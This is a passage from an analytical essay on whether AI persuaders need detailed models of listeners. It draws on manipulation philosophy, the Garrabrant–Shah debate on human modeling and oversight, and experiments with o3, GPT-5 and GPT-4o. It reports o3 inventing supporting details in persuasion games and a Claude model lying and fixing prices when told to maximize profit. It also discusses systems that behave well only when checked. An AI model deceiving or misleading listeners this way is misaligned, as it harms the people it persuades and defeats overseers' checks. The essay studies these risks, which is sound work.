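Without the article, the parties differed by more than one point among the online workers and by about 2.5 among the professionals, but all four groups moved toward the senator's position. The evidence that they moved in the same direction is stronger than the evidence that they moved by the same amount. Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats in both samples, and chance would not easily explain the difference among the online workers. The estimate for Democratic professionals is small enough that their true shift could be zero. Coppock argues that differences in effects, which he doesn't rule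 out, are rarely large enough to matter politically. He also argues that information almost never pushes a group the other way, and he found no such backlash in any of his experiments.

This weakens the case for fine modeling because a persuader gains from telling listeners apart only if different messages work best on them. Let $\tau_g(m)$ be the effect of message $m$ on group $g$, and let $w_g$ be that group's share of the audience. The gain from giving each group its own best message, compared with sending everyone the single best one, is

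$$\sum_g w_g\max_m \tau_g(m)\;-\;\max_m\sum_g w_g\,\tau_g(m).$$

Tailoring messages to different groups gains nothing if each message affects every group equally. It also gains nothing if Republicans respond twice as strongly as Democrats to every message, since the same message is still best for both. In either case, the advocate could choose its message by testing a few versions on a general sample.

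But parallel movement doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one message moves Democrats by five points and Republicans by three, and another does the reverse. Both messages move both groups in the intended direction. In an evenly divided audience, sending everyone the same message gains four points on average, while sending each group the message that moves it more gains five. Measuring this advantage in practice requires experiments that compare targeted messages with the best general one.

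Coppock also limits his claim to facts and arguments, excluding what he calls *group cues*, messages about who supports a policy. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill tends to raise support among Republicans and lower it among Democrats. An advocate therefore needs to know whom it is talking to if it uses endorsements, but it can leave endorsements out and rely on evidence.

Emotions may also matter less than a persuader would expect. In an earlier draft, Coppock (2019) imagines a progressive whose uncle argues at Thanksgiving for a border wall. She leaves furious with him and slightly more opposed to the wall, but also slightly more willing to spend money on other border security. The example illustrates how someone can dislike a message and still be moved by it. An advocate that misses the engineer's irritation may still persuade him a little. But the participants in Coppock's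 experiments had agreed to take a survey, whereas an irritated engineer can close the window. Knowing what annoys him may help keep him reading, even if it doesn't make the evidence more convincing.

### Misunderstandings and misleading evidence

Teachers could object that a good explanation depends on what the student has got wrong, which a general lecture may never address. The engineer opposes the bill because he believes that only a new law could change its threshold. A sentence about the clause that lets the regulator revise the threshold might help him, but fifty comparisons of testing methods won't.

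Defenders of rough models can reply that the advocate needs to know only what the listener has said. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Andy remarks to Barbara that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does, but she expects Andy to disagree if she just says so. Instead, she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Because Andy has stated his doubt, she can answer it with a fact he can weigh, without knowing his age, fears or personality.

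People can't always state what they have misunderstood, because it may seem too obvious to mention. The parent may assume that "outside testing" means checking whether a chatbot is suitable for children. The advocate can discover this by asking the parent to describe in her own words what the bill would do, and a model limited to stated reasons can include her answer. The legislator is a harder case if she cites the cost of the bill but actually fears losing a donor, because answering her point about cost won't change her vote. An advocate limited to stated reasons may fail to persuade her and would have to accept that.

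The reply narrows the view. An audience-level model is enough to make a general case, but the best explanation for a particular person also uses what she says, and working out her mistake from her answer takes some reasoning about her mind. On this narrower view, the advocate can still do this without a personal profile.

A more serious objection is that a persuader can make a falsehood look like evidence. Alexander mentions that tobacco companies paid for accurate research into other causes of disease, which drew attention away from smoking. A reader could check every study, find no errors, and still be left with the wrong overall impression.

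Suppose the claim is false, so that a typical set of 50 outside test comparisons has 20 favorable results and 30 unfavorable ones. A dishonest advocate shows the engineer only the 20. If the engineer believes they are all there is, he multiplies his odds by $1.5^{20}$, or more than 3,000. An honest advocate with a true claim and the full set of results would have multiplied them by only 58. The false claim therefore looks better supported than a true one reported in full, and the deceiver needed to know almost nothing about the engineer except that he wouldn't ask about the missing studies.

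Invented evidence is harder to sustain, but an AI can produce it quickly. If an advocate cites 25 studies and each takes ten minutes to check, the engineer needs over four hours to check them all. He will probably check two at most.

The best reply is that listeners don't have to check alone. The engineer can ask how many comparisons exist, and a deceiver must then invent a number that the engineer might look up. An opponent of the bill who joins the conversation has a reason to bring up the 30 missing results. A public list of all planned studies would let anyone notice that results are missing. All these remedies depend on somebody besides the advocate knowing where to look, and a private conversation between one person and an AI may not include anyone who does. Researchers have begun to study how often people believe the falsehood in that situation, using experiments in which they permit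 an AI to lie.

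## The view that the knowledge is shared and the use differs

On the third view, knowing a listener well makes a persuader neither honest nor dishonest. Its honesty depends on what it wants the listener to believe and how it persuades him. A dishonest advocate that shows the engineer only the 20 favorable comparisons may know as much about him as an honest one that shows him all 50.

Suppose the advocate's listener model predicts, for each message $m$, how confident the engineer will be afterwards that the bill is a good idea. Call this prediction $q(m)$, and let $q^*$ be the confidence he would reach if he had all the evidence and enough time to examine it. A persuader that only wants his support solves

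$$\max_m\;q(m),$$

and an honest one solves

$$\min_m\;|q(m)-q^*|.$$

The honest advocate and the deceiver use the same predictions about how messages will affect their audience. If the full evidence would leave the engineer 60 percent confident, the honest advocate chooses not to send a message that would make him 90 percent confident.

The honest advocate has the harder problem because it also has to estimate $q^*$, which depends on the evidence and on what the engineer cares about. An advocate could also bring him to the right level of confidence by the wrong method, such as frightening him with a lurid story until he was 60 percent confident. This case fits Massimo Renzo's view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, that a manipulator can get people to do what they have good reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The third view therefore needs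 an account of honest methods as well as honest aims.

### What a manipulator has to know

Most philosophical accounts treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. These accounts differ in how much a manipulator has to know about the target.

Taken literally, bypassing reason means changing someone's behavior without any deliberation on their part, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Someone who could do this would need to know how minds work in general but nothing about the individual. Few everyday manipulators can do it. A person being guilt-tripped, for example, still deliberates, but does so badly.

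Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, qualify the idea. They define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. These weaknesses can be biases that most people share or one person's fears, hopes or money troubles. They mention a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenage users felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them.

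A manipulator of this kind has to know both a target's weakness and what the target will fail to notice. The advocate that keeps mentioning the parent's sleepless nights depends on her not seeing the pattern, because she could allow for it if she did. An honest advocate may also need to know that she lies awake, so that it can answer her worry calmly or leave it alone. It would use what she overlooks only to point it out to her. One objection is that nagging and guilt trips hide nothing. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at hidden influence.

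Manipulators and honest persuaders share the most knowledge under the trickery account. In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's attitudes fall short of them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should fit the situation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this account the most influential but rejects it. To make the parent worry too much, Noggle's manipulator has to judge how worried she ought to be and understand what worries her. The honest advocate needs the same knowledge to make her worry fit the facts.

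In Claudia Mills's account, a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, so he has to know what will look like a good reason to his target. An honest advocate has to know this too, because a good reason won't persuade someone who thinks it's a bad one.

Noggle's 1996 account counts an influence as manipulative if the influencer regards the resulting state of mind as faulty. If two advocates with identical listener models told the parent the same frightening story, but one thought her fear was proportionate and the other thought it was exaggerated, only the second would be manipulating her. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the state really is faulty, so they would judge both advocates the same way. Their standard is easier to apply to a language model, whose opinions are hard to establish, but it would also count an advocate that made an honest mistake as manipulative.

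Pressure can require very little knowledge. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times needs to know only that his parents will get tired. Other kinds require more, and to threaten the legislator with the loss of a donor, the advocate has to know which donor she depends on. Joel Rudinow counts pressure as manipulation only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. An honest advocate might also want to know about the donor, but it would not use that knowledge to threaten the legislator.

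Noggle's more recent account (2025) treats both trickery and pressure as ways of inducing a mistake. With pressure, the mistake is acting against one's own better judgment. On this account, a manipulator needs to know which mistakes the target tends to make, and so does an advocate trying to help her avoid them.

### Knowing a bias in order to avoid exploiting it

Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 percent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 percent die. A surgeon could use this framing effect to get the decision she thinks best. She has to word the risk somehow, and even if she gives both figures, one must come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that a deliberate choice of wording can still be wrong. It compares the surgeon's situation to a crowded subway, where passengers can't help bumping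 into each other, but a man still does wrong if he uses the crush to bump a rival for a job off the train.

The AI advocate has the same choice, since it can tell the parent that outside testers catch 90 percent of serious faults or that they miss 10 percent. Suppose that 70 percent of parents support the bill after hearing the first wording and 50 percent after the second (all these numbers are invented). A manipulative advocate uses this difference to choose the first wording, while an honest one can use it to realize that it should give both figures. An advocate that knew nothing about framing would still have to choose a wording, and might pick the first because it sounds more natural.

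Ignorance of framing effects does more harm if the developers let the advocate try out wordings and keep whichever wins the most support. The advocate would end up telling every parent that testers catch 90 percent of faults, even if nobody involved had heard of framing effects. The encyclopedia entry describes a similar algorithm, which varies what a website shows people and keeps whatever makes them more likely to buy a product or vote for a candidate. Philosophers disagree about whether such an algorithm manipulates anyone, since it may not intend to.

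On Michael Klenk's account, manipulators don't care whether their method shows people real reasons to change their minds. Such a persuader needs to know only what works. An honest persuader also has to know whether a method works by giving the listener a reason, and so may need a better model of the listener.

Susser and colleagues apply a related test to *nudges*, ways of presenting a choice that steer people without forcing them. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because the labels work openly and help people make informed decisions. They find it more questionable for a cafeteria to put healthier food at eye level, because this relies on a bias that customers don't notice, though they add that the benefits might justify it. Knowing how people choose food helps in designing both the label and the shelf.

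These examples support the claim that honest persuaders need to know about common biases, but not that they need a profile of each person. Framing affects people in general, so an audience-level model is enough to guard against it. The developers could also require the advocate always to give both figures, and then only the developers would need to know about the bias.

Personal weaknesses are harder to handle this way. A true story about a harmed child may inform most parents but overwhelm one whose own child died last year. An advocate that doesn't know about the death can't leave the story out for that parent alone, but it can ask before telling it or leave it out for everyone. Such caution can replace much of the personal knowledge, but the advocate then gives up some material that would have helped other parents understand the risk.

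### Garrabrant and Shah on doing without human models

Garrabrant, who had argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* for keeping models of people out of powerful AI, debated this two years later with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. Shah agreed that a system that models people is closer to manipulating them, and that developers should perhaps not build AI for some tasks that require a lot of human modeling. But he thought it much less likely that there was a plausible path to safe AI with very little human modeling.

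One of his reasons is that a system learns about humans from human oversight itself. If people judge only whether a physics system gets the right answer, it may learn little about them. If they also judge how it reasons, it learns about them as it learns to satisfy them. Both men accepted this. Garrabrant considered it a drawback of relying on human oversight, while Shah concluded that developers who kept human models out would have to give up oversight that could make the system much safer.

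Shah guessed that judging a physics system's reasoning as well as its results might multiply the information it contains about humans by ten, a number he said he had made up. For a sales or marketing system, the increase would be perhaps 1 percent, because the system needs information about people anyway. An AI advocate is much more like the sales system, so its developers would gain almost nothing by sparing it from human oversight.

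Garrabrant replied that he wasn't claiming AI without human models would probably work. He thought it possible that developers could build a powerful AI that only does science, that this AI would be safer, and that it would be enough to save the world. All three would have to be true, but he thought the chance was large enough to deserve much more attention than it was getting. He also thought that a system that works out how to reason without learning from people may reason in ways nobody understands, while one that learns from people is hard to check for manipulation. He wasn't sure which was worse and wanted researchers to explore both approaches. Shah thought that, as a whole plan, the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

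By then Garrabrant's main reason for calling human modeling close to manipulation was that an overseer can't tell the two apart, whereas the 2019 argument had mostly been about what a small design error could do. He thought that after twenty years of effort, researchers might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about people is trying to manipulate them or has a legitimate purpose.

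A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose that one system in a hundred is manipulative, and that researchers have a detector that goes off whenever a system is thinking about people. A manipulative system always sets it off, and an honest physics system does so 1 percent of the time. If a physics system sets it off, the probability that the system is manipulative rises from 1 percent to

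$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times 0.01}\approx 0.50.$$

Honest and manipulative AI advocates both set off the detector every time, so an alarm leaves the probability at 1 percent. The third view relies on a difference in aims, which this detector can't detect. Shah agreed that oversight is harder when a task comes close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic that people could manage it. The oversight under discussion included looking inside a network for signs of deception and testing what a system would have done in other circumstances.

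### Language models already contain models of people

Garrabrant's alternative would mean training a system on something other than human behavior. Developers of today's language models start with human text, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, 2026) explains why this teaches a model about people. During its first stage of training, a model learns to predict how a text continues, and the best prediction often depends on what someone in the text believes or wants.

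In one example, a model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he has been quietly pursuing the same job, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write a continuation like this, a model has to represent what Linda doesn't know, what David wants, and how a writer would likely use both in the story. So a model can learn how one person misleads another without being trained to mislead.

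Marks and colleagues argue that later training mostly refines one character, the Assistant that users talk to, and that the model portrays it by reusing what it learned about other characters. They cite experiments in which researchers found patterns of activity that appear when a model processes text about sycophantic or secretive people. When the researchers activated these patterns artificially, the Assistant became sycophantic or secretive too. Other researchers partly broke down a pattern for "evil" into simpler ones, including one for psychological manipulation. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may make their case look stronger than it is, because patterns reused from a model's first training may be easier to interpret than new ones.

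Withholding the engineer's personal profile from an AI advocate therefore wouldn't remove what the underlying model has learned about pride, fear or embarrassment. But having that knowledge doesn't show that the advocate has a good causal listener model of him. A story may state a character's motives outright, but the advocate would have to infer the engineer's from a few typed sentences and predict how he will react to a message nobody has sent before.

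The more pressing question is which part of the system uses this knowledge. If the Assistant's character governs what the system does, an honest Assistant could use its understanding of fear to avoid alarming the parent. The instructions also matter. A Claude model told to maximize profit in a simulated business fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether there is more to the system than the Assistant character. In one possibility they discuss, the underlying network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. In another, the network only simulates the Assistant, much as a computer runs a program, and has no goals beyond doing so accurately. Developers could infer much less about the whole system from the Assistant's honesty in the first case than in the second.

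### If only the aim differs

People who hold the strong claim can accept most of this and still find it worrying. If honest and dishonest persuaders know the same things, safety depends on developers giving the system the right aim and preserving it. But training can shift aims, and a system that understands its inspectors may satisfy them without being safe.

Defenders of the third view can answer that people already accept human professionals having knowledge they could misuse. A surgeon knows how to frighten a patient into an operation, and her patients wouldn't be better off if she didn't understand fear. But a surgeon with bad aims reaches only her own patients, and her colleagues may notice, while copies of one AI advocate could repeat the same fault in a million private conversations.

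The advocate's methods are easier to inspect than its aims. A reviewer can read the transcripts to see whether it gave the parent both figures. A week later, researchers can show the engineer whatever the advocate left out and ask whether he still supports the bill. They can also tell the parent exactly how the advocate tried to influence her and ask whether its case still seems good to her. These checks would catch a good deal of manipulation, but they wouldn't distinguish between Noggle's two advocates, who tell the same story but hold different opinions of it. They could also miss an advocate that behaves well only when it expects a check.

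This reply applies to any system trained on human text, but a system that persuades people constantly practices using what it knows about them to change their minds. Shah doesn't think researchers should try to keep AI from modeling people altogether, but would still steer AI toward physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.

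## Can a persuader succeed without working out what the listener thinks?

Shah's suggestion to steer AI away from sales makes most sense if selling gives a system practice in working out what people think. But a salesman can also memorize one good pitch and use it on everyone, and a language model has been trained on more pitches than any salesman has heard. Moore and colleagues ran three experiments that help distinguish these two ways of persuading. They compared human persuaders with o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and released in April 2025.

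### A game of selective disclosure

In the policy game, a persuader wins by revealing some facts and withholding others. The persuader and the target exchange written messages about three proposals, in one of five settings that range from AI policy to meat in school lunches. In the AI setting, each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect the safety of language models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, but the target is missing four. The target also likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of the three outcomes. In the "shown" games, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" games, it has to ask or guess.

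Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust equally. It gives a proposal one point for each of these the proposal raises, takes away one for each it lowers, and counts any effect it doesn't know about as zero. It knows that proposal C raises speed. It doesn't know that A raises speed, that B raises both speed and trust, or that C lowers safety. All the other effects are neutral.

| What the target has learned | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
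|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| The fact about A | 1 | 0 | 1 | A and C tie |
| The facts about A and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

A persuader who wants A must reveal that A raises speed and that C lowers safety, and say nothing about B. There are 16 ways to choose which of the four missing facts to reveal, and only this one makes A the outright winner.

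The right facts to reveal depend on the target's values. If the target liked safety and speed but disliked public trust, B's effect on trust would count against B, and the target would choose A even if it knew everything. A persuader that can't see the target's values therefore can't tell whether it has to hide the facts about B. To win reliably, it has to find out what the target knows and wants, and predict how each fact would change the target's choice, before revealing any. This is why Moore and colleagues treat success in the hidden games as a sign of planning theory of mind.

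### Against a listener that responds only to facts

In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal given its values and what it knew. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. It believed every fact it was told and ignored rhetoric. If two proposals tied, it kept whichever it had preferred first.

Luck rarely wins this game. The persuader must reveal two particular facts out of the nine and avoid two others. If it picks facts at random $n$ times, possibly repeating itself, its chance of winning is

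$$\frac{7^{n}-2\cdot 6^{n}+5^{n}}{9^{n}}.$$

There are $9^n$ equally likely sequences of picks, and $7^n$ of them avoid both harmful facts. Subtracting $6^n$ for each useful fact removes the sequences that miss it, and adding $5^n$ corrects for those that miss both, which would otherwise be subtracted twice. The chance of picking both useful facts and neither harmful one is largest at $n=6$, at about 7.5 percent.

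Each kind of persuader played about 200 games in each condition. The human results came from 124 participants in the team's 2025 study. In the hidden games, o3 won 6 percent, no better than random disclosure, while the human persuaders won 29 percent. In the shown games, o3 won 65 percent and the human persuaders won 22 percent. People apparently made little use of the extra information, whereas o3 depended on it.

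In the hidden games, the human persuaders asked an average of 6.1 questions about what the target knew or wanted and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. In one published conversation, where the target is a program, o3 opens by praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust. It doesn't ask how the target feels about these effects until its fourth message, and the target dislikes both. o3 then claims that the proposal's effect on safety is about three times as large as its other effects, although the game gives no sizes, and calculates that the proposal it favors wins. The target keeps its choice. One human who won began by asking the target what it was choosing and what it liked and disliked.

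### Which persuader needs to know the listener

In every game, a target who knew everything would reject the persuader's favorite, so these win rates don't measure persuasion in general. The persuader for A has to withhold true facts, and it can't choose which ones without knowing what the target already knows and wants.

A persuader for B, facing the target in the table, could reveal everything in its first message and win without asking any questions. It could also make some mistakes and still win, since 6 of the 16 possible selections make B the outright winner. Moore and colleagues didn't run this version. Their design suggests, though they don't draw this conclusion, that the hidden games measure the listener model a persuader needs to mislead by omission. A persuader doesn't need that model if the listener would choose its proposal after hearing all the facts.

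The persuader for B won't win every time. If the target disliked public trust, full disclosure would lead it to choose A. A persuader that cared only about winning would want to find this out and keep quiet about B's effect on trust. An honest persuader would disclose everything anyway. It doesn't need a model of the listener because it is willing to lose when a fully informed listener would still disagree.

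Real debates are harder for an honest persuader than this example. The target here takes in nine short facts without effort. Hundreds of facts may be relevant to a safety bill, and an advocate with limited time still has to choose among them.

The game is also unusually hard for a dishonest persuader because the targets' values vary at random. In one published game, the program disliked student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness. Real listeners have more in common. If nearly everyone in an audience likes safety and trust, a persuader for A can leave out the same facts about B every time, without asking any questions. The advocate that hid a clause from the software engineer had this easier task, since most people who maintain open-weight models would dislike a clause that regulates them. A persuader needs a detailed model of the individual to mislead by omission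 mainly when listeners differ in ways that change which facts to hide.

### Against people

In the second experiment, people replaced the program as targets. The researchers told each target which outcomes to like or dislike, and paid them a dollar if they chose the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, the targets acted on their own values, which they had reported in a survey beforehand. The percentages below are the shares of games in which the target chose the persuader's favorite proposal.

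| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% of 43 games | 34% of 44 games |
| People with assigned values | Shown | 66% of 35 games | 35% of 62 games |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% of 23 games | 37% of 57 games |
| People with their own values | Shown | 94% of 18 games | 54% of 48 games |

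Against people, o3 no longer did worse than human persuaders when it couldn't see the target's views. Its small leads in these hidden games could be due to chance, but it still did far better than the 6 percent it had managed against the program. It asked very few questions in the hidden games, averaging 0.4 per game with targets who had assigned values and 0.6 with targets who used their own, and it revealed 4.4 and 5.1 facts respectively. The human persuaders asked 1.6 and 1.3 questions and revealed 1.9 and 2.6 facts.

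Moore and colleagues then worked out what the program would have chosen after the same conversations. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 would have succeeded in 2 percent of cases instead of 51, and the human persuaders in 2 percent instead of 34. So neither o3 nor the humans were succeeding by finding the right two facts.

Part of the difference comes from ties. In the earlier example, a target who learns only that A raises speed finds A and C equally good. The program stays with C, but a person who knows that the other player wants A may choose it, since it is just as good for them. People made the same choice as the program would have in 61 percent of games. By their assigned values, their choice was equally good in another 20 percent and better in 19 percent. They almost never made a worse one, which is evidence against the idea that o3 won simply because people reason badly.

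People also volunteer what they think. When one target asked how a proposal would help marine ecosystems, her question revealed something about what she knew and cared about. A persuader can build a stated-reasons model from such remarks without asking. But if o3 had used such remarks to pick the right facts, those facts would have convinced the program too.

In the published conversations, o3 made up details to support its case. It had been told only that an ocean-energy proposal would raise energy production, improve marine ecosystems and help coastal economies, but it told the target that 2 percent of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral, and that the turbines would endanger less than 0.01 percent of local fish and birds a year. In a conversation about school lunches, it mentioned studies in which too much choice led children to throw away up to a fifth of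 their trays. A rule against misstating the game's nine listed facts wouldn't have caught these inventions. The researchers counted only statements about the listed facts, so their figures don't measure how much the invented details helped. Their experiments are good evidence that a persuader can do well without finding out what the listener thinks, but much weaker evidence that an honest persuader can.

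o3 also wrote messages two and a half to three times as long as people did. Length doesn't seem to explain its success, since in the games with assigned values longer messages went with fewer wins once the researchers took other differences into account. The number of facts revealed made no clear difference either, though with only nine facts available the game can't say much about information density, which large experiments on political conversations measure better.

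### How much it helps to know the listener's views

The last row of the table could support the view that strong persuaders need a listener model. o3 won 17 of 18 games against people with their own values when it could see what the targets knew and cared about, but 10 of 23 when it couldn't.

These numbers are small partly because Moore and colleagues excluded many games. The second experiment produced 413 games with 152 participants. They dropped 47 unfinished games and 182 in which the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values. The third experiment produced 422 games with 79 participants. They dropped 52 unfinished games and 224 in which the first choice didn't fit the target's survey answers. That last rule removed 75 percent of o3's finished games and 49 percent of the human persuaders'. Since the targets made their first choice before the persuader said anything, the people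 who talked to o3 may have differed from the others to begin with.

When the researchers put the mismatched games back in, o3's improvement from seeing the targets' views in the third experiment was no longer distinguishable from chance. It still led human persuaders in the shown games, and now clearly led them in the hidden games too. The larger sample therefore strengthens the evidence that o3 can beat people without seeing the target's views, but weakens the evidence that seeing them helps o3.

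Still, o3 won more often in every experiment when it saw the target's views, by 59 percentage points against the program and by 15 and 51 points against people. Only the first difference is secure, but it would be surprising if the information were worthless to a persuader. In the third experiment, o3 saw only answers to a few survey questions about the topic, not the target's age, fears or money troubles. If the improvement is real, it supports asking people what they care about more than profiling them. It is also consistent with the claim that the very best persuaders model each listener, because o3 did best when it had the least to guess about the target's views.

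### Weak planning or a missing ability

o3's failure against the program in the hidden games could mean that it can't model a listener, or only that it plans a conversation badly. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 has an associative theory of mind, which matches cues to arguments, and lacks a causal one. They accept that the behavior they observed can't settle this. The difficulty could lie in planning over several steps, in memory, or in a target that never volunteers anything, which is unlike the cooperative conversations a language model learns from. The test had some noise as well. A language model, GPT-4o, decided whether each message revealed a fact, and in a check of 74 messages it missed 8 of the 34 that did.

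The team's earlier experiments with o1-preview, an older OpenAI reasoning model, point toward planning. Moore and colleagues found that it won 78 percent of the shown games, so it could calculate which facts to reveal once it knew the target's views. In the hidden games, it revealed 2.3 facts in its first message, before it could know which would help, while people revealed 0.5. People's win rate rose from zero after one message to 29 percent after eight, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

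The researchers then changed the instructions for the hidden games. A hint that the persuader might ask about the target's preferences didn't help. But o1-preview won 60 percent of games, up from 20 percent, when it first read a transcript of a well-played game. It won 80 percent when it had to choose on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact. Each version had only 20 games, so these percentages are rough. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, improved only with the forced choice. Non-reasoning models didn't improve, even though they asked more questions.

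o1-preview, then, could use the target's answers but usually failed to go and get them. That is a thin barrier against manipulation, because a developer could remove it by changing the format of the conversation. It also means that a model's failure to ask questions in ordinary use is poor evidence that it couldn't plan around a listener's mind if something in its instructions or training led it to try.

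### Tests on newer models

o3 was more than a year old by the middle of 2026, and its 6 percent says little about what later models can do. Testing them isn't simple, since most tests of theory of mind ask a model about a conversation without putting it in one. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PersuasiveToM*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about 525 written dialogues. In one of them, Bob tries to talk Alice into touring a botanical garden when she would rather go shopping. GPT-4o correctly identified what the persuader wanted 99 percent of the time. It was much worse at saying whether the other person was willing to go along at a given moment. It got this right 50 percent of the time, while people scored 85 percent and guessing would give 33. Yet it judged whether a persuasion strategy was effective almost as well as people did, at 98 percent.

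A model with these scores might know which pitches work and still lose track of what the listener thinks. That would be consistent with a memorized pitch, but choosing answers about Bob and Alice doesn't show what the model would do in Bob's place.

Researchers can put the model in Bob's place and let another program play Alice, but the result depends on how realistic she is. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued with people who rated their belief after each of its messages. About half of them barely moved. The rest mostly changed their minds early and then moved partway back toward their original belief. Ordinary language models playing the listener followed this pattern less closely. When a language model judged how human the listeners seemed, it gave these models 65 points out of 100 and real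 people 80. Swapping one artificial listener for another also changed which persuader looked best. These findings are a reason for caution about results such as Cheng and You's, in which language models learned to persuade other language models.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using characters with fixed rules as the listeners. Each model had to make these characters believe certain things by moving people and objects between rooms, without speaking to them. To make Olivia wrongly believe that a laptop is in the break room, the model can bring her and the laptop there, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to the reception. To make her correctly believe that it is in the break room, the model can stop after the first step.

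GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of the tasks that involved a false belief, compared with 55 percent for human participants, about 48 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also turned each task into a set of questions about a finished story. In 74 of the 440 false-belief tasks, GPT-5 achieved the goal by acting but got at least one of the matching questions wrong. Tests made up only of questions may therefore miss an ability that some newer models show when they act.

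Both people and models found it easier to produce true beliefs than false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of its odds with a true one. Slater and colleagues explain that producing a false belief requires hiding something from the character, while producing a true one doesn't. The persuaders for A and B differ in the same way, so these results support the idea that a persuader most needs to know what the listener has seen and heard when misleading by omission. But the gap was much smaller for GPT-5. If it keeps shrinking, the extra difficulty of misleading people will protect them less.

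GPT-5 didn't have to find out what anyone thought in these tasks. The characters believed whatever they had last seen, and GPT-5 had a full account of what they had seen. This made the tasks more like the shown games, where o3 already did well, than the hidden ones. The tasks don't show whether GPT-5 would ask a stranger what she thinks before trying to persuade her.

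## What moves opinions in large experiments: information or knowledge of the person

o3 beat human persuaders while asking almost no questions, but the policy game gave it only nine facts to reveal. Experiments on real political opinions can compare two things a persuader might rely on: how much information it offers, and what it knows about the person.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such study, which had 76,977 adult participants in the UK and used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and in the average condition they moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers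 came from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They released these figures in a preprint in July 2025, and *Science* published the study later that year.

### What a profile added

The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. First, they gave the model information about the participant. In the first experiment, this was the participant's rating of the position and the reasons they had typed, which is close to a stated-reasons model. Later experiments added a profile that included age, gender, education, party, ideology and trust in AI. Second, they trained some models on conversations that came with such profiles. Third, they gave the profiles to a separate program that chose among the model's possible replies.

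Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The gain is probably real, but it is only about a twentieth of what an average conversation achieved. Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Personalizing the conversation | 0.43 points |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 points |
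| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Choosing each reply with a persuasion reward model (open-weight models) | 2.32 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 points |

This is some evidence against the strong claim. If persuading well required a detailed picture of each listener, giving the model a profile of each one should have helped a lot. Defenders of the claim can answer that the model didn't need the profile because people reveal so much about themselves as they talk.

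### What the successful prompts had in common

The researchers also assigned each conversation one of eight prompts at random. In the basic prompt, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In the information prompt, they told it to present many high-quality facts and pieces of evidence. The information prompt moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt moved opinion 1.37 points more than the basic one.

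Two prompts that rely on understanding the listener did worse than the basic one. In *deep canvassing*, the persuader asks about the other person's views and listens to them before arguing. *Moral reframing* ties the position to values the audience already holds, for example by presenting a safety bill to a patriotic listener as a matter of national strength. Listening could still be useful despite these results. In a seven-turn conversation, every turn spent on a question leaves one fewer for evidence, and the models may have canvassed badly.

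To find out what made the better prompts work, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. They used a language model to extract 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. The researchers estimate that information density accounts for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75 percent among models that AI companies had trained for release.

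The researchers assigned the prompts, not the number of claims, so the 0.30 points may include the effects of other things the prompts changed, such as how confident the model sounded. But the pattern supports the view that information can produce most of the persuasion even when the persuader has only a rough picture of the audience.

### A reward model that predicts the listener

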